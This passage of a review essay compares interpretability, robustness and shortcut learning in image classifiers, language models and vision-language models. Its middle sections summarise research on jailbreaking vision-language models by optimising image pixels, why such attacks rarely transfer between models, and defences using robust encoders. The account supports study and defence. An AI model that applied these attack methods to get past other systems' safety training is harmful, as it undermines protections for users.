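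The maps can still be useful. In a sentence beginning "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", a small transformer correctly predicted a singular verb. All three methods indicated that it had relied on "recovery", which is singular but isn't the subject. If they are right, the model got the correct answer through a shortcut that would fail in a slightly different sentence.

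### Is attention an explanation?

Attention weights gave language researchers another possible map of which words influenced a model's answer, one that the convolutional classifiers of the 2010s didn't offer. For each position in the text, an attention layer computes weights that add up to 1 and determine how much that position draws on the others. A large weight on a word doesn't necessarily mean that the word caused the answer.

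In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of text classifiers built on recurrent networks. The weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based scores for the same words. They could also construct very different attention weights that left the predictions nearly unchanged, so neither set of weights could be the only explanation for a prediction.

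Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the constructed weights were not a fair comparison. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each example and left the rest of the model unchanged, although a model learns its attention together with its other parameters. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to have different attention, the new weights were less useful to a simple second model than the originals. They concluded that attention can be one plausible explanation without being the only faithful one, and that the dispute is partly about the meaning of "explanation".

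Someone who wants to know which words affected an answer can measure that directly with a saliency method or by removing words, as Bastings and Filippova argued in 2020. Sawant and Krejčí reach a similar view in their review. Attention weights show where information may have moved, but not what the information was, how later layers changed it, or whether the output depended on it. These limits aren't specific to text, so attention maps from vision transformers deserve the same caution.

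### Feature visualisation without pixels

In image networks, researchers can also investigate what a neuron responds to by computing an ideal input for it. They start with noise, use the gradient to find which pixel changes would raise the neuron's activation, make those changes and repeat. Everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the image is evidence of cause and not just of correlation. For the curve neurons, every run produced curves, even when the researchers rewarded the program for variety, which is good evidence that these neurons don't respond equally strongly to something else.

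The method doesn't transfer easily to language models, because the gradient usually leads to embeddings that match no token. The same problem slows down automatic attacks. The result would also be harder to interpret. The computed image for a dog-head neuron in InceptionV1 has impossible geometry, but a person can still recognise the snout and eyes. A reader would recognise much less in a string of unrelated tokens that excites a neuron. The curve researchers could also rotate a curve one degree at a time and plot the neuron's response, but there is no similar way to move gradually from one word to another.

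People who study language models therefore depend more on reading the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, which can mislead them. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activity of one early-layer neuron over 10 billion tokens. In 16 of the 20 strongest examples, it fired on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". It also responded to many unrelated phrases, which someone reading only the strongest examples would have missed. Paper titles explained less than half of another neuron's firings, and the rest were on section headings, although the neuron had seemed to identify the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly.

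Top examples mislead in vision too. Ferrando and colleagues had a model describe features from the images that activated them most, and it often named an animal when the feature responded to the background, such as the branches around a bird. The birds were in the images only because birds sit on branches. This is the spurious-feature problem, except that the explanation, rather than the classifier, relies on the accidental cue.

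Language models have the advantage of readable output. Researchers can calculate which tokens a neuron makes more likely and compare them with the inputs that activate it. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that fire at the end of a sentence and found that, as expected, these neurons raise the probability of most capitalised words. The comparison is especially clean in a one-layer model, because a neuron there affects only the next token.

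Ferrando and colleagues similarly used a language model's output to explain visual features. They gave a vision-language model a blank white image, added one sparse autoencoder feature to its internal activations, and prompted it to describe the image. This required no search over pixels or tokens. To score a description, they generated new images from it and measured how often such an image activated the feature more strongly than a random photograph did. On Gemma 3, descriptions from blank images scored 68%, while descriptions from the images that most activated the feature scored 72% to 79%, depending on how the active regions were marked. Using those images while also adding the feature raised the score to between 79% and 84%.

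## What models that read both images and text show

An image classifier and a language model usually differ in their training as well as their input. A vision-language model allows a closer comparison because it can receive the same question as an image or as text. For example, a researcher can show it a photograph of a green cube or type "a green cube". The same weights produce both answers, so model size and the amount of post-training can't explain a difference between them.

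### How an image reaches a language model

Most open vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connector, either a single matrix or a small network, converts each list to the length of the language model's embeddings. The language model then processes the converted lists alongside the text embeddings. Each text embedding must come from a fixed vocabulary, but an image embedding can take any value the connector produces.

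*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes the two stages of training LLaVA, a widely used model of this kind. The first stage trains only the connector, on captioned images. The second trains the connector and the language model together, on example questions and answers about images. The image encoder normally comes from CLIP, whose image and text encoders were trained together to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings.

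This design limits what the comparison can show, because the encoder has its own data, loss and size, and the connector has had far less training than the language model. A weakness that appears only with images could therefore come from the pixels, the encoder's training or the connector. CLIP, the usual encoder, isn't purely visual either, because it learned from captions, as Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. Researchers can narrow down the cause by replacing one part and keeping the others.

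### Images are the easier way in

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried to make chat models produce toxic output. The search methods they tried on text rarely worked against Vicuna, but adjusting the pixels of an image easily worked against models that also accept images.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, confirmed this on a larger scale. They optimised images against 30 models, one at a time, and jailbroke every one in fewer than 500 gradient steps. Models whose language part had received safety training took about as long to jailbreak as the others.

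These results favour Jain's view that discrete text gives some protection. But Schaeffer and colleagues note that adding an image encoder to a chat model can undo some of its safety training, which could also help explain the results. A fairer test would attack the finished model through images and through text, with the same amount of computation for each.

### Attacks that work on one model and fail on the next

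An attack transfers if an input designed to fool one model also fools another. Adversarial images often transfer between classifiers, and text jailbreaks often transfer between chat models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a public model and then use it on a private one.

Schaeffer and colleagues expected images that jailbreak one vision-language model to work on others, but they found almost no transfer across more than 40 models. Sharing an image encoder or a language model with the attacked model made no difference. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

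Images optimised against one model transferred only partially, and only to near-copies of that model. One experiment used four models with the same starting weights, three of which had trained on additional data. With an image optimised against the first model, that model's answers scored about 87.5% on a scale of how harmful and useful they were. The same image raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. An image made for one model also lost most of its effect on versions of that model from later in training. Transfer became strong when the attacker could optimise against eight near-copies of the target.

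Schaeffer and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is the connector. They found no transfer between two models that began with identical parts, one with its connector and language model trained together from the start and the other with its connector trained alone first. The second is that a picture has far more possible versions than a short piece of text, so an optimiser can easily find one that exploits a single model's quirks. This can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on classifiers also have an enormous number of pictures to choose from, and those attacks transfer.

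Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, developed the connector explanation. Suppose a model computes a score

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x, and w is a list of weights. A second model stores the same information in rotated form, as Q⁻¹φ(x), and uses the weights Qᵀw. The rotations cancel, so the two models give every input the same score, and an attacker who alters x changes both scores equally. An attacker who instead adds δ to the representation changes the first score by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the best attack on the first model typically has about 1% as much effect on the second, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction.

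Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks that changed the pixels transferred between the classifiers, but attacks that changed their inner layers mostly didn't. In language models, attacks on the embeddings didn't transfer between independently developed models. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, which had nearly identical representations. Text attacks on vision-language models could also transfer, with success rates on new models ranging from 0% to 100%.

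Gupta and colleagues think that a language model receives an image much as it would receive a change to its internal activations, because each connector translates images in its own way. When they bypassed the connector and optimised the numbers it passes on, the attacks transferred. The comparison is partly an analogy, since two vision-language models do receive the same pixels. But altered pictures don't transfer perfectly, so the models evidently respond differently to the strange pictures an attacker produces.

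The transfer of adversarial images is one of the few results that differ between classifiers and vision-language models even though both take pixels as input. These images often transfer between classifiers but rarely between vision-language models, so the difference must come from how developers build and train the models, though it may also come partly from the attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule out transferable images, and they expect that better optimisation might find some. Early text attacks also failed until someone wrote a better search program.

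### Which robust encoders stay robust

If attacks enter through the image encoder, a developer could replace it with an adversarially trained one. Earlier defences of this kind kept the new encoder's outputs close to CLIP's so that it would work in an already trained model. Malik and colleagues argue that this requirement limits how robust the encoder can become, so they retrained LLaVA with each new encoder.

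They first looked for a cheap way to predict which encoders would suit a language model. They fitted a single matrix W that converts a robust encoder's output φᵣ(x) into CLIP's output φ꜀(x), by lowering

1 − cos(φ꜀(x), W φᵣ(x))

They then attacked each converted encoder while it classified pictures by comparing them with captions. Encoders adversarially trained on web-scale captioned images kept much of their robustness. Those adversarially trained only on ImageNet kept much less, even though they were robust at classifying ImageNet pictures.

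Models built around the better encoders answered 11.7% more image questions correctly under strong attack, on average, than models with the older replacements. They also produced less toxic text when given an adversarial image with a harmful request, although no one had trained them against jailbreaks.

Malik and colleagues conclude that captions matter as well as scale. Their comparison doesn't fully separate the two, because the encoders trained with captions also had far more data. Testing an encoder adversarially trained on an equally large set of images without captions would settle the question.

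Adversarial training of the whole vision-language model helped only when the encoder was already robust, in which case it improved performance under attack by another 4.3%. When the model used the ordinary CLIP encoder, the same training worsened performance on both clean and attacked images. The language model apparently can't learn to compensate for an encoder whose output an attacker controls.

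Randomly changing the image before the model reads it also worked surprisingly well. Under attack, an ordinary model went from almost no correct answers to about as many as the robust models. But the attacker in that test didn't know about the changes. Athalye and colleagues broke similar defences for classifiers, so this one needs an adaptive test before anyone relies on it.

### The same examples as pictures and as words

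In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model draws the same conclusion from examples given as images as from examples given as text. They photographed simple toy objects, so that the pictures couldn't have been in any training data, and wrote a description of each. In one task, the model learned that a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", then had to name a yellow cube. The examples support both answers equally, since "dax" generalises by shape and "fep" by colour.

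Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini all leaned towards shape overall. In the tasks that taught them new categories, they did so more strongly with photographs than with descriptions. When they had to pick the odd one out from a set of objects, Gemini again relied on shape more with photographs, but Claude and GPT-4o mini relied on it more with descriptions. Of these two reversals, only Claude's was statistically significant.

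The models also relied more on colour when a description mentioned it before shape. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models treat a description as reflecting its writer's choices. A photograph of a cube shows its colour whether or not the colour matters, but people writing a description tend to mention only what is relevant, and may put the most useful word first.

If that is right, pictures and text lead to different conclusions partly because they provide different evidence. The phrase "a green cube" omits the size, lighting and angle that a picture would show. A better-matched test would use long descriptions that list every visible feature in random order. Until someone runs that test, the experiment shows that one set of weights can generalise in two ways, but not that the difference between pixels and tokens is the reason. The result also gives developers reason for caution if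 they test a model's judgement with written scenarios and then deploy it on camera images.

### Errors that more reasoning doesn't fix

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, those five averaged 85.8%.

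Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less on these questions than on text and symbols, probably because the language model can only reason about what the encoder passes on. For example, if the encoder loses the steam above one mug, the language model can't recover that detail by reasoning for longer.

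The 73% figure depends on which questions the benchmark contains, and it is not an error rate. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one model from a panel had failed it. If the panel was worse at images than at text, this rule would have selected harder visual questions. The reasoning result is less open to this objection because it compares each model with itself.

*TuringSpace* (2026) reports a similar weakness in spatial puzzles that models solve by clicking and dragging on a screen. Misread images caused 57.1% of frontier models' failures, most often because a model misjudged depth. Even in puzzles that required mentally rotating or folding an object, 35 of 63 failures began with a misread image. Letting the models see the results of their actions didn't solve the problem, because they misread those too.

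The weakness is smaller in better models, however. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Misread images accounted for 39 of Gemini 4 Argon's 56 additional failures. Perception therefore improves from model to model, which would be surprising if pixels themselves caused the difficulty.

### Shortcuts in models trained on the web

Waterbirds and CelebA test whether a network learns a shortcut from a small, lopsided dataset. Vision-language models learn from such large and varied data that nobody can list the shortcuts in advance, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for them in a model's mistakes. They collected 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and searched for those where a misleading feature seemed responsible, such as an umbrella that led the model to answer that a sunny day was rainy. GPT-4o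 flagged 1,717 candidates, and people accepted 194 of them.

To check that the feature caused the error, the researchers generated ten new images with it and ten without it for each question. They kept a question if accuracy differed between the two sets by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models. This left 124 different spurious correlations.

On the original questions, all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, and the best scored 37.9%. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The way the original questions were selected exaggerates the problem, most obviously for GPT-4o, which scored 15%. Scores were higher on the generated images, reaching 51%, but every model still scored at least 30 points lower than on ordinary questions.

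Step-by-step reasoning helped little. Warning the models about misleading features helped more, and raised GPT-4o from 16% to 42% on the original questions. Fine-tuning on generated images with misleading features helped most, and raised a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters from 35% to 78% on correlations absent from the fine-tuning data. The improvement on new correlations is encouraging, because the extra datasets that Tu and colleagues gave BERT had helped mainly by providing counterexamples to one particular shortcut. But only about 25 of the correlations were available for the final test, and the model lost about 14 points on ordinary questions, much as avoiding shortcuts lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds.

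Some of these shortcuts may come from text rather than images. Gideoni and colleagues cite research in which vision-language models miscounted the legs of a three-legged chicken, apparently because the language model had learned that chickens normally have two. Yang and colleagues asked their questions only with images, so their results don't show whether a shortcut is in the encoder or the language model. Researchers could test this by describing the same scenes in words and checking whether the umbrella still misleads the model.

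### Data predicts robustness better than size

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 public models of the CLIP type. These models don't write answers. They classify a picture x by finding the caption whose embedding is most similar to the picture's:

label = the c that maximises similarity(φ(x), ψ("a photo of a c"))

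where φ is the image encoder and ψ the text encoder. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and their training sets ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion captioned images.

The researchers measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on two other datasets. CelebA has one spurious feature, the person's gender. UrbanCars has two, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow, and both suggest the wrong type of car. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the models come in the same order on both measures and 0 means no relation.

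| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size no longer predicted robustness when there were two shortcuts, but the amount of data still did. Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger versions gained 2.6 points on ImageNet and lost 4.2 points on the worst group of UrbanCars. Larger size helped in 12 of the comparisons and hurt in 13, so that loss isn't a general rule.

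Data selection also mattered. Models trained on a filtered set of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion. Sarridis and colleagues go too far in attributing the whole difference to curation, because the makers of the better dataset also enriched it in other ways. Models trained on larger and better-curated datasets still tended to do better when the model family and image settings were held constant. This fits the 2022 finding by Fang and colleagues that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its training data.

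Those comparisons rely on models that other people had trained. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training data. Their spurious feature was the faint trace that image compression leaves in a picture, which people rarely notice. They assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 compression settings and varied the share of pictures that followed the assignment. As the share rose, a ResNet-50 relied more on compression to recognise objects. At high shares, it also became less accurate on ordinary pictures.

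They then trained networks in the same way as CLIP, on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images. The sets differed in how closely the topic of a caption matched the camera settings. The camera settings again misled models more easily when the match in their training data was closer. Since the architecture and the number of images stayed the same, the correlations in the data must have caused the difference. The effect appeared with both labels and captions, so it doesn't depend on one way of supervising a network. This is some of the clearest evidence for the training explanation, although it covers only image encoders.

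### Do image and text models converge?

If separately trained image and text models come to represent the world in the same way, findings about one should often hold for the other. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that sufficiently capable models do converge like this, whatever kind of data they learn from.

Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures to compare image models with language models. For a photograph of a dog, for example, they listed the pictures that an image model placed closest to it and the captions that a language model placed closest to its caption, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared on both lists. They found that the overlap grew as language models became more capable. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also reports striking similarities between models that shared no training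 data. It cites an experiment in which one trained matrix was enough to connect an unmodified image encoder to an unmodified language model, which could then caption pictures.

Later measurements differ on whether the trend continues with newer language models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that it levels off. The paper also cautions that two models can seem similar on a small dataset because the dataset contains no better neighbours. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues if the captions are informative enough. But the similarity between an image model and a text model remains far below that between two models of the same kind.

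Gideoni and colleagues think the remaining gap is permanent because pictures and captions contain different information. In their tests, the image model gave one pair of photographs a similarity of 0.96 (where 1 means identical), but the captions scored only 0.44. Another pair had almost identical captions, at 0.97, but unrelated pictures, at −0.06. Across the dataset, similarity scores from an image model and a text model differed by about three times as much as scores from two text models. The difference was only slightly smaller between the two halves of CLIP, which were trained to agree.

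They also worked out when a single matrix could translate perfectly between two models. If vᵢ is the first model's representation of concept i and wᵢ is the second's, such a matrix exists exactly when

Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ = 0 implies Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ = 0

for every choice of numbers aᵢ. In other words, any relation such as "king − man + woman = queen" that holds in the first model must also hold in the second. Gideoni and colleagues tested 15,455 analogies with words and with pictures. Text models ranked the right answer among the top ten more than 75% of the time, and image models less than 45%.

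The paper concludes that no matrix can align text and images, but the analogies rule out only an exact translation from text to images, because some relations hold in text and fail in images. A vision-language model needs to translate from images to text, which can work by discarding information. The argument also requires analogies to hold exactly. Real analogies hold only approximately, and an approximate translation may be good enough.

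Another of their experiments tests transfer from images to text, the direction that matters here. They trained LLaVA after removing every captioned image of certain things, such as pizzas and umbrellas. Its encoder had learned to recognise these things from labelled pictures alone, and its language model had learned the words for them. If the two parts organised concepts in the same way, a connector trained on other things should have linked these pictures to the right words without examples. The model named the missing things in 21.5% of pictures of them, compared with 87.3% when training included them. A much smaller model did so in 1.2%, compared with 84%.

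So the parts share too little structure for most concepts to carry over automatically, though the larger model's 21.5% suggests they share some. *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities*, which seems to be a shorter account of the same research, adds that reasoning and examples in the prompt don't fix existing failures.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models trained on different kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data show the same world and the models pair the same states of it during training. Language models and image models don't train on matching pairs, which would explain why they align only partly.

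Gupta and colleagues' image attacks failed to transfer between models because each model represented images differently. The researchers point out that if future models converged on the same way of representing images, an attack image that broke one model might break many.
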